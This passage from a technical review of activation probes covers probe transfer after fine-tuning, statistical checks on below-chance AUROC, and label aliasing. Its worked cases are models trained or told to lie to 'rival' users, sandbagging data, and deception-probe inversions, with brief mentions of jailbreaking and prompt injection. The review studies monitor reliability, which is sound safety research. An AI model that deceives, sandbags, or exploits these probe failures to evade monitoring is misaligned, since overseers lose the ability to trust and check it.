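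The truth probes of Du and colleagues transferred about as well. On the fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's probe was within four percentage points of the accuracy of a probe trained on the fine-tuned model itself, on all six datasets. These probes read the last token, just before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so they may partly have detected the coming answer.

In the same study, however, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of its fine-tuned versions. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. This steering test doesn't give an AUROC, but it suggests that directions tied to a behaviour that fine-tuning teaches may change much more than directions for truth.

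Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested probes that predict a number instead of a class. They asked three base models for estimates such as the average income in an occupation, and fitted probes to predict the answers from activations on a neutral sentence naming the occupation. They then applied the probes to the chat versions, which often refused such questions, and compared the predictions with answers they got by jailbreaking (prompting a model to get around its refusals).

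The base probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model on many attributes, especially for countries. They did much worse on some others, particularly for political figures and invented people, where the chat model's own probes were often poor too. Moving to the chat model changed both the weights and the answers used as labels, so a failure could mean that the chat model's estimates were different. The successes may also be overstated, because the researchers reported each probe's best layer and tested on the chat model's answers instead of held-out entities.

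The strongest evidence that fine-tuning damages probes comes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained probes for four properties on two small chat models, then modified the models in twelve ways. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, did little harm. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, the median AUROC fell by 0.037, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05, and 13.75% dropped below 0.70. Across all the modifications, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes trained on XSTest. New probes trained on the modified models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so most of the information was still linearly readable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning, but its XSTest probes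 clearly degraded after the models were fine-tuned to refuse.

These losses are hard to reconcile with Shire and Kim's results. Only 2 of the 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer in the first half of their study lost 0.05 or fell below 0.70, even though turning a base model into a chat model is a much larger change than training a small adapter. Both studies used harmful prompts from the same dataset, WildGuardMix. But Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, averaged over all tokens, and tuned the penalty on large weights, while Duan used at most about 600 examples and read only the last token. Noisier probes that rely more on low-variance directions should transfer less well, which could explain part of the difference. Researchers should therefore check whether a better-trained probe transfers before concluding that fine-tuning moved a representation.

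### Realigning the activations without labels

When a probe loses accuracy, researchers can test whether a change of coordinates is responsible. They run the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. Since the fit doesn't use the concept's labels, the map can't learn the classification directly. Duan tried this on 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair. In all 111, the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the score back above 0.70. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs of activations made the scores much worse, so the repair depended on pairing the two models' activations for the same prompt.

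Alpman and Altun used a fitted rotation to transfer probes between unrelated model families. Across 30 pairs drawn from six models, difference-of-means probes kept between 94% and 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on tasks about the prompt. On a set of mathematics problems, the rotated probe kept roughly 95% of its above-chance AUROC, even though its cosine with the target model's own probe was only about 0.13. As in Tsatsos's study, the angle between probes predicted performance poorly.

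A plain rotation is a better default than more flexible maps, which matched the activations better but transferred the probes less well. A map that also equalised the variance across directions raised the cosine between mapped and actual activations from 0.60 to 0.68, but lowered the median AUROC on the four main tasks from 0.88 to 0.85.

The transfer method itself can produce an inversion. Alpman and Altun also tried describing each activation by its similarity to a set of reference sentences. On one test for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), probes transferred this way scored 0.43, which they attribute partly to reversed signs. With the same models and test prompts, centring the activations first raised the score to 0.61, and using a rotation instead raised it to 0.85.

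### How unusual an inversion is

A probe for a property of the prompt usually keeps ranking examples correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. None of Tsatsos's 16 transfers, counting both test sets, lost more than 0.015, and Shire and Kim's main comparisons changed by less than 0.006. Duan's results are much worse, but if 13.75% of the probes scored below 0.70 after LoRA training, at most 13.75% can have scored below 0.5.

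"Fine-tuning changes representations" is therefore too general to explain a reliable inversion, since fine-tuning also changed the representations of Tsatsos's successors. These studies are a much weaker guide to training that rewards a model for acting against what it represents, as in Jayabahu's deception game. Inversions may be more common under such training.

The own probe's result narrows down the explanations. In the table below, "high" and "inverted" mean that a score is clearly above or below the range that random directions reach on the same examples, and "chance" means that it is inside that range. Two of the combinations are contradictory because they pair an own probe at chance with a transferred probe that is high or inverted. The transferred probe is itself a linear classifier, so if it scores reliably far from 0.5 in either direction, some linear classifier can separate the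 classes. The own probe must then have failed for a reason other than the classes being linearly inseparable.

| Transferred probe | Own probe high | Own probe at chance |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | The old direction still separates the classes. It remains open whether the probe reads the concept or something correlated with it, such as wording, and whether the representation changed in directions the probe can't detect. | The own probe's fit failed, perhaps because it had too few labels or its training data differed from the test data. Whether fine-tuning changed anything is open until a better fit is available. |
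| **Chance** | The classes are linearly separable, but not along the old direction. The concept may have moved, the coordinates may have changed, or the old probe may have relied on low-variance directions or on a correlated property that no longer separates the classes. | Neither probe finds the concept at this layer and position. Fine-tuning may have erased it, moved it elsewhere or made it nonlinear, or both probes may be too weak to find it. |
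| **Inverted** | The old direction separates the classes in reverse. The concept may have reversed along it, a correlated property may have changed its relation to the label, or a low-variance component or the coordinates may have flipped. | The own probe's fit failed, since reversing the old probe's sign would separate the classes. The cause of the inversion is as open as in the cell to the left, and the researcher needs a working own probe before going further. |

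## Checking that a below-chance score is real

A probe can score below 0.5 because the test set is small, because the researcher picked the lowest of many scores, or because of how the researcher split the data. All three can happen without any change in the model, so researchers should rule them out before interpreting the score. The easiest checks use only the existing scores, while the hardest require collecting new activations.

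### Sampling error

Because AUROC is a proportion of positive–negative pairs, it varies from sample to sample like any other proportion. If the scores of both classes come from the same distribution, its average is 0.5 and its variance, as given in *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020), is

variance = (n₀ + n₁ + 1) / (12 × n₀ × n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of negative and positive examples. The square root of the variance is the standard error.

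| Examples per class | Standard error | Middle 95% of chance scores | Distance of 0.40 from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.39–0.61 | 1.7 standard errors |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.42–0.58 | 2.4 standard errors |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.46–0.54 | 5.5 standard errors |

With 50 examples per class, an uninformative probe would score 0.40 or lower, or 0.60 or higher, about 8% of the time, so a score of 0.40 is weak evidence of a real effect. With 500 per class, scores that far from 0.5 would occur less than once in ten million tests.

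The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. With 20 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers, it is 0.065, higher than with 50 of each.

The formula can also understate the standard error. It assumes that the two classes' scores have the same distribution, but an AUROC of 0.5 requires only that neither class tends to outrank the other. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) simulated two classes of 1,000 examples each, with equal means and very different spreads. The AUROC averaged 0.500, but its standard deviation was 0.0155, compared with 0.0129 from the formula. With equal class sizes, the true standard error can be up to 22% larger than the formula's, and the gap can be wider when the smaller class is also more variable.

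Grendár's alternative estimates the standard error from the examples' scores. For each positive example, the researcher records the share of negatives that it outranks, and for each negative, the share of positives that outrank it. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set of shares divided by n₁, plus the variance of the second divided by n₀. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) points out that the variance depends on the data once the true AUROC differs from 0.5, so the usual formula doesn't work for an interval around an observed AUROC such as 0.40, but Grendár's does.

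Both calculations treat the examples as independent, but probe datasets often contain several versions of the same statement. Suppose the 500 examples in each class are ten paraphrases each of 50 statements. If paraphrases get nearly identical scores, the standard error is close to 0.058 rather than 0.018.

Grouped examples can shift the chance level when a classifier trains and tests on the same groups. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, recorded brain activity from ten people looking at faces and ten others looking at houses. A classifier told the two apart with 82.4% accuracy. But when the researchers divided the same people into two arbitrary classes, each half faces and half houses, accuracy still averaged 78.5%, because the classifier could recognise individual people. They recommend a permutation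 test that reassigns whole groups. Shuffling single examples would have put chance at 50% and made the 82.4% look far stronger than it was.

### Searching layers and datasets

A standard error describes a single test that the researcher chose in advance. If 30 independent tests each have 50 examples per class and no signal, the lowest AUROC will be about 0.38 on average. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, a score would have to be below about 0.32 to count as below chance at that sample size, or below about 0.44 with 500 examples per class.

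The correction is too strict for neighbouring layers because their activations are similar and their scores tend to rise and fall together. A permutation test can account for this. The researcher shuffles the test labels, recomputes the AUROC at every layer with the same shuffled labels, and keeps the lowest value. After repeating this a thousand times, the researcher compares the observed minimum with the thousand minimums from shuffled labels. If the search also covered datasets, token positions or models, the shuffled runs must cover them too.

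*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a search can produce false positives if it isn't corrected for the number of tests. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some regions appeared to respond because the researchers had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early text model, with random weights. It correlates the main components of each layer's activations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences and finds some scattered, nominally significant results.

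Correcting for multiple comparisons removes those correlations. It doesn't help in a harder case the paper describes, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a random network. A simple probe on the random BERT also did better than chance, because even random layers pass on some information about which words are in the input. The paper therefore recommends repeating the whole analysis on networks with randomised weights. For an inversion, this would mean measuring how often a probe transferred between the same two datasets inverts in such a network.

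A permutation test, which shuffles the labels, doesn't replace the comparison with random directions. On data like Yen's biographies, a very low score could pass the test and still be typical of the scores random directions get.

### Threshold and scale errors

A probe's accuracy can fall far below 50% even when it scores every positive example above every negative one. Suppose 90% of the test examples are positive, but all the scores after fine-tuning lie below the threshold set before it. The probe then labels every example negative, so its accuracy is 10% even though its AUROC is 1.

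Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a small transformer on worked Sudoku solutions and fitted 243 probes, each to detect whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box. They trained the probes at the point where the puzzle's clues end, then applied them unchanged at later steps of the solution. As the grid filled up, the probes' AUROC stayed at about 1.0 for the middle layers and dipped only to about 0.98 for the last layer. Their accuracy, however, fell steadily towards zero, which on its own would suggest that the representation was breaking down.

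Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the drop to the probes' fixed offsets. Early in a puzzle many digits are missing from many rows, and near the end almost every digit is present almost everywhere, so the best threshold changes. Their accuracy measure also magnified the drop, because it counted a prediction as correct only if the probes were right about a digit in all 27 rows, columns and boxes. If each probe were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, only 6% of predictions would count as correct.

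Probes that predict a number have an equivalent problem with R², which compares a probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. If the predictions are perfectly correlated with the truth but spread three times too widely around the right mean, every error is twice the true value's distance from the mean, and R² is 1 − 4 = −3. A constant error of two standard deviations gives the same result. A negative R² therefore shows only that the predictions are worse than guessing the mean. To find out whether they run in the wrong direction, a researcher should look at the sign of the correlation.

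Neither error affects AUROC, but a mistake in the labels does. If one dataset codes deceptive answers as 1 and the other codes honest answers as 1, a good probe will appear to invert. Reading a few of the highest- and lowest-scoring examples in each dataset will usually reveal the mistake within minutes. An inversion can also occur with correctly coded data if the two labels are mutually exclusive, since a probe for one will tend to give low scores to examples of the other.

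### Splits that turn balance into bias

Brain-imaging researchers found systematic below-chance scores well before people began probing language models. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An experiment has four runs, and each run presents conditions A and B once. To balance the order, A comes first in runs 1 and 2, and B comes first in runs 3 and 4. Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the measured signal is 10 on every first trial and 20 on every second. Over the four runs, both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference.

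Suppose we train a classifier on runs 2 to 4 and test it on run 1. In the training data, condition A has the values 10, 20 and 20, with a mean of 16.7, and condition B has 20, 10 and 10, with a mean of 13.3, so the classifier learns that A is higher. In run 1, A measured 10 and B measured 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so the accuracy is 0%.

The order of the trials was balanced over the whole experiment but not within the training and test sets. Removing part of a balanced dataset leaves the opposite imbalance in the rest. If the two classes have exactly the same mean over the full dataset, with equal numbers of each in every part, then

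δ_train = −(n_test / n_train) × δ_test,

where each δ is the difference between the class means in that part of the data and each n is its number of examples per class. A difference-of-means probe uses δ_train as its weights, so w · δ_test is negative in every fold, and the probe inverts with no signal anywhere.

Below-chance accuracy can occur even when the class means differ slightly. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, traced below-chance accuracy in small samples with weak effects to this dependence between the training and test means. A toy dataset illustrates their account. It has twelve examples per class and a real but tiny difference between the classes, and the classifier got seven of the eight examples in one held-out set wrong.

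The same effect appeared in a forum discussion of probes on LLaMA-2-13B. As a control, a researcher had shuffled the model's weights and trained truth probes on 80% of about 3,000 statements, half saying that a city is in a certain country and half saying that it isn't. Some of the accuracies on the remaining 20% were below 50%. Truth in these data is an XOR of whether the city and country match and whether the sentence is negated, so neither feature predicts the label alone. Particular words are also roughly balanced between true and false statements.

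Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true. If the training set happens to include all five true ones and three of the false ones, a probe may learn to associate "India" with truth. The two statements left for testing are both false, so the probe would get both wrong. When the researcher switched to 10,000 generated inputs, the accuracies far below 50% disappeared.

Leave-one-out testing has a related flaw that doesn't depend on the features. A probe that learns nothing could always output the proportion of positives in its training set. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, that proportion is 49/99 when a positive example is held out and 50/99 when a negative one is. Every positive therefore gets a slightly lower score than every negative, and the AUROC of the 100 pooled scores is 0.

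The more strongly a real classifier falls back on the average, the more it is affected. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested several classifiers on completely random data. Regularised logistic regression, the usual method for probes, had a mean AUROC of 0.23, while random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers averaged 0.48. The bias was strongest when the signal was weak. On some of 49 public benchmark datasets, leave-one-out testing of logistic regression gave an AUROC of 0. None scored below 0.4 after a correction that gives every training set the same class mix by removing one training example of the class opposite to that of the held-out example.

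Another remedy is to balance each fold exactly. Görgen and colleagues get 50% in their example by leaving out two runs at a time, one in each order. Randomising the order of the trials works less well because the accuracy averages 50% over many experiments, but any single experiment gives 0%, 75% or 100%. Keeping a statement and its negation in the same fold is the equivalent of leaving out two runs for probe data.

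Görgen and colleagues also recommend a test that finds such errors even when their cause is unknown. The researcher runs the same analysis on the design variables instead of the measurements. In their example, running it on the trial number gives 0% accuracy, which identifies the trial number as the cause. A researcher with an inverted probe could replace the activations with the answer letter, the template number or the prompt length. Tsatsos got a result of this kind when prompt length alone scored as low as 0.21 in one group of prompts.

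Faulty train-test splits can affect a researcher's own probe. They can also affect a base model's probe tested on a fine-tuned model, if the test prompts were held out from the same set used to train the probe. They can't explain an inversion between two datasets collected separately, because the choice of training examples doesn't change the test set.

### Deception probes that inverted

Two forum studies from 2026 illustrate these checks. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An independent researcher reproduced the nine published values from Apollo's released scores, then ran similar probes on five smaller Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

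The probes used three of Apollo's datasets: role-playing dialogues (84 honest and 203 deceptive), insider-trading dialogues (80 and 91), and sandbagging responses (512 and 420), in which a model deliberately answers test questions badly. The 70-billion-parameter model generated all the responses, and the smaller models only processed them as input. The researcher averaged each model's activations over the whole response at a layer 27.5% of the way through the network, then fitted a logistic regression to the averages.

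On held-out examples from the same dataset, the models' mean AUROCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.91. Across the 30 transfers from one dataset to another, the mean was 0.468, which suggests probes that had simply stopped working. But that average concealed a consistent inversion. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored as follows:

| Parameters | Model family | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
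| 1 billion | Llama 3.2 | 0.205 |
| 2 billion | Gemma 2 | 0.186 |
| 3 billion | Llama 3.2 | 0.221 |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 0.157 |
| 9 billion | Gemma 2 | 0.273 |

Sampling error can't account for these scores. For 512 and 420 independent examples, the standard error under chance is about 0.019, so even the highest of the five scores is about 12 standard errors below 0.5. Correcting for a search over 30 transfers makes no practical difference, and the two datasets were separate. However, the five results are not independent, because the same text and labels were used for every model.

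The probes' scores on their own kind of data were less reliable. Before the transfer tests, the researcher set a minimum score of 0.94 for the role-playing probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the probe fell just short at 0.9365. Scores from single training and test splits ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, since only about 17 honest dialogues were available for testing. Sandbagging probes, by contrast, scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on their own data in every model, including the smallest. The researcher suspected that these probes were using some shortcut in the text.

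Reversing the sign of the role-playing probes would have raised their scores on sandbagging to between about 0.73 and 0.84. The researcher noted that this is not a general fix, because knowing when to reverse the sign requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

In a follow-up, the researcher tested whether the inversion depended on which tokens the probe averaged over. The role-playing data are free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers with structured tags and some reasoning. The researcher compared averaging over the full response with using only its last four tokens, and fitted a separate role-playing probe for each. The researcher also replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that stated only the selected answer, and kept the original label.

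After exploring the design on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researcher fixed it and ran it on Llama-3.2-3B, with 912 sandbagging examples:

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

In the first column, which matters most for judging the inversion, both rows used the same model, layer, responses and labels, but the AUROC went from far below chance to about four standard errors above it. Anyone who claims that this model represents sandbagging as the opposite of deception would therefore have to explain why the inversion doesn't appear on the last four tokens. The probes were fitted separately, so the difference could come from the directions they learned, the activations they scored, or both.

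The fixed sentence had opposite effects under the two rules, and these effects differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The researcher later found that the code had treated some training responses as new messages when they should have continued an existing one. After this was corrected, the difference was 0.395, and all four AUROCs were within 0.01 of their earlier values.

The researcher says the experiment does not show that formatting alone caused the original inversion. Removing the tags made little difference in the exploratory tests, and the fixed sentence removed much more than formatting, including the reasoning that Apollo used to label a response as sandbagging. The experiment also does not show that the probes detect deceptive intent, or that the result holds for other model families. On Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence barely changed the full-response score. The interval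 also treats the trained probes as fixed, so it omits variation from fitting them to different dialogues.

The inversion is also harder to interpret because the sandbagging questions came from different source datasets, and the source alone predicted the honest or deceptive label with an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that responded to the subject of the questions could therefore score very high or very low without detecting deception. The opposite effects of the fixed sentence also appeared within each source, but one source had only 21 deceptive examples and another had only 29 honest ones.

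No one fine-tuned a model between training and testing in either study, so a change in the weights can't explain these inversions.

### What a report of an inversion should include

- The AUROC with an interval, the number of examples in each class, and the number of independent groups they form.
- Every layer, token position, dataset and model that the researcher tried, with a correction for the search if the reported score was not chosen in advance.
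- The individual transfer scores as well as their average, and AUROC or a correlation alongside any accuracy or R².
- Confirmation that the labels have the same coding in both settings, and that the unchanged probe still works on held-out data from its original setting.
- How the data were divided, with related examples kept together, and the result of running the same analysis on surface features such as length or answer position.
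- The range of scores from random directions on the same test examples, and preferably from a network with randomised weights.
- The score under at least one other reasonable choice of tokens to average.

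## When the probe learned a different label

An inversion that passes these checks is real, but the probe may never have measured the property it is named after. The fitting procedure uses only activations and labels, so it can't distinguish two labels that agree on every training example. The resulting probe may follow either label or a mixture of both. This problem, called label aliasing, has no visible effect until someone applies the probe to data on which the two labels disagree.

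### Two labels, one set of scores

In Jayabahu's deception game, the model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite value to a rival. Each trial therefore has two natural labels, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes:

| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

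Suppose one researcher trains a truth probe on ally trials, and another trains a probe for the prescribed answer on the same trials. The labels are identical, so with the same settings the two probes have the same weights and give every future example the same score. Testing on held-out ally trials can't show which label a probe learned, because the labels agree there too.

On rival trials the labels are opposites. Take two rival trials, one with a true bit of 1 and one with a true bit of 0. If the first scores higher, the pair counts as correctly ranked for truth and wrongly ranked for the prescribed answer. If the second scores higher, the reverse holds, and a tie counts as half for both. For a probe trained on ally trials, it follows that

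AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

A truth probe that scores 0.03 on rival trials therefore scores 0.97 as a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu checked this identity at 751 combinations of model run and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. That confirms the code works but isn't evidence about the models, because the identity follows from the labels alone.

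The sum is exactly one only if the labels are opposites in every test example. When a question has four possible answers, three are false, so a probe that followed the prescribed answer would not necessarily rank the true answers in reverse.

### A worked example

Suppose the activations have two relevant axes, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The truth axis has a mean of +1 when the true bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0. The answer axis has a mean of +2 when the prescribed answer is 1 and −2 when it is 0. Truth then has a strength of 1 and the answer a strength of 2.

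On ally trials, the class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the class difference is δ = (2, 4). The noise is equal in every direction, so the best probe points along δ, as w = (1, 2) does. Its class separation is d′ = 10/√5 = 4.47, which gives an AUROC of 0.999.

On rival trials, the difference between the means changes sign along the answer axis. The means for true bits 1 and 0 are (1, −2) and (−1, 2), so δ = (2, −4). The probe's d′ is (2 − 8)/√5 = −2.68, and its AUROC is 0.03. A probe that uses only the truth axis, with w = (1, 0), has a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92 on both kinds of trial.

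Changing the two strengths changes the transferred score:

| Truth strength | Answer strength | Ally-fitted probe on ally trials | Ally-fitted probe on rival trials | Truth axis alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.998 |

In every row, the model represents truth in the same way for allies and rivals. In general, if truth has strength s and the answer has strength r, the transferred separation is

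d′ = 2(s² − r²)/√(s² + r²).

The probe inverts whenever the answer is the stronger of the two. Yang and colleagues derived the same condition for shapes and colours, and the prescribed answer here corresponds to their interaction part. The middle row shows that aliasing can also produce a score at chance, which a researcher might mistake for erasure.

Suppose the researcher instead trains on equal numbers of ally and rival trials, labelled by the true bit. The answer axis is positive for half the trials with a true bit of 1 and negative for the other half, so it no longer helps to predict the label. The fitted probe points along the truth axis and scores 0.92 on both ally and rival trials. The probe fitted only to ally trials scores higher on ally trials, at 0.999, so a researcher who chose between the two by their scores on held-out ally trials would pick the one that inverts on rival trials.

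Before fitting a probe, it helps to list the other properties that could predict the label and count how often each agrees with it in the training set. Any property that always agrees with the label is a possible alias, and only examples where the two differ can rule it out.

### Truth and negation

The problem also arises with plain statements of fact, in models not trained to deceive. A true statement such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" pairs a city with a country it is closely associated with. Adding "not" makes the statement false but leaves the association in place. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that a feature like this association could make true and false statements separate in opposite directions in different datasets.

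The probability a model assigns to a statement can also be an alias for truth. In Llama-2-70B, this probability correlated with truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words and their negations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe trained only on statements without "not" could therefore be detecting truth, association or probability.

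Marks and Tegmark found that the geometry depended on the layer and model size. In early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and aligned in later layers. For statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the directions were opposite in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model. A probe trained on one of these datasets and tested on its counterpart could therefore invert at one layer and transfer well at another, even without fine-tuning.

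Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put this into an equation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

activation = topic mean + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction. True affirmative statements lie further along it than false ones, while negated statements show the opposite order.

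The alias here is the product τp, which equals τ for affirmative statements and −τ for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, while negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two vectors is ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², so the sign of the transferred score again depends on whether t_G or t_P is longer.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions on five of six topics in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and classified statements on the remaining topic. The general direction was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate for affirmative statements but had near-zero accuracy for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements didn't reverse the labels of negated statements as consistently. True and false negated statements largely overlapped along it, as they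 would if the two components were about equally strong.

The same two directions appeared in the Llama-3-8B base model, so instruction tuning did not create them. Someone who trained a probe on the base model's activations for affirmative statements and tested it on the chat model's activations for negated ones might have blamed fine-tuning for a failure already present in the base model.

Training on both kinds of statement largely solved the problem, and logistic regression then reached 94.5% accuracy on topics it had not seen. But removing one alias may leave others. After Bürger and colleagues deleted both directions from the training activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that some features correlate with truth only within a topic. In a forum discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general direction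 might itself be a combination of other features. The respondent conceded that the study could not rule this out, because it could not test every possible change in the data.

### The deception game

Jayabahu tested for aliasing in models that had learned to deceive. The system prompt states the bit, for example as the value of an access flag. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value in a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their meanings change randomly between trials, so a probe can't predict the true bit or the prescribed answer just by detecting which letter the model is about to produce.

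The original rewards for answering an ally were +1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a false one. For answering a rival, they were +1.5 for a false answer and −2 for a truthful one. The intended policy, deceiving only rivals, earns 1.25 per trial on average. Deceiving everyone earns 0.25, which may help explain why three of the four model families failed to learn the intended policy with these rewards. Gemma-2-9B learned it in all three training runs. Qwen2.5-14B learned it after the rewards were changed so that deceiving everyone no longer earned a positive average reward.

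For comparison, Jayabahu also gave models without this training a system prompt telling them to lie to rivals. In each case, the probes were logistic regressions on the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. One was trained on ally trials only and the other on ally and rival trials together. Both used the true bit as the label, and both were tested on held-out rival trials:

| Model | How it came to deceive | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed probe |
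|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (mean of three runs) | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

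The scores are from the final layer. In the first five rows, the mixed probe shows that the true bit was still linearly readable from the activations. The ally-fitted probe's scores on the same activations would, on their own, suggest that the model had reversed or hidden its representation of the truth.

However, the mixed probe was trained on rival trials with their correct labels, and it also had about 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted probe. Jayabahu did not compare the probes using equal numbers of examples, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. A shortage of examples seems unlikely to push a probe to 0.006, but we can't treat the size of the gap as a measure of aliasing. The scores have no confidence intervals because the study did not keep exact class counts for these tests.

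The mixed probe is not the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. If it were, the cosine between their weights would be −1, but in the final layer it was between 0.53 and 0.59 for the four reward-trained models compared. Similarly, in the worked example, the cosine between w = (1, 2) and the truth axis is 0.45, yet the two probes rank rival trials in opposite orders.

### Inversion without fine-tuning

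The two instructed models in the table inverted with no additional training, so inversion can't be a sign of reward training. Jayabahu's first results seemed to link the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 in the instructed version. But the instructed version was also worse at the game, lying on only 73.5% of rival trials and answering allies correctly on 90.2%.

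In other model families, eight pairs of models allowed a fairer comparison because both models in each pair always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 for both, so the apparent effect of reward training on the final-layer score did not recur once behaviour was the same. A probe read three tokens earlier was slightly less inverted in the reward-trained models, so the two training routes may still produce different representations.

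Checkpoints from three reward-training runs of Llama-3.1-8B show that comparing two stages of training can be misleading. The final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying on at least 90% of rival trials, then fell to near zero. In one run, the entire drop happened while the lying rate rose by about six percentage points. At every checkpoint, though, a middle-layer probe could still identify the true bit in 86% to 100% of rival trials. A researcher with only one checkpoint from each side of the drop might mistake it for a sudden reorganisation of the model's knowledge.

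The ally-fitted probe's accuracy also depended on the layer within a single model. In one of the reward-trained Gemma runs, it was still accurate at layer 16, fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there.

Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference between layers in models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the prompt named a particular user. As Jayabahu describes their work, probes trained where the models answered truthfully could have learned to predict either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. When the models answered untruthfully, probes at middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer, while those at later layers sometimes matched the output. Probes trained on correct labels within the untruthful contexts did nearly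 as well as probes in truthful ones. So aliasing doesn't always lead to inversion, and middle layers may be a better place to look for information about the correct answer.

### Models that gave rivals a constant answer

The last two models in the table gave allies the true bit but gave rivals the same value every time, whatever the true bit was. Because the bit was 1 about half the time, this constant answer was false on roughly half of rival trials. That rate alone might suggest that the models had partly learned to deceive. Splitting it by the true bit reveals the constant answer, because the rate is 100% for one value of the bit and 0% for the other.

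Their ally-fitted probes did not invert, scoring 0.815 and 0.969, even though the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth on every rival trial. Whether a probe inverts therefore depends on what the model computes as well as on aliasing in the training labels.

A small change to the worked example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the second axis carries the answer the model is about to give instead of the one the game prescribes. If the model gives every rival the same answer, rival trials no longer differ along this axis, and δ is (2, 0). The ally-fitted probe, with w = (1, 2), then scores 0.74 instead of 0.03.

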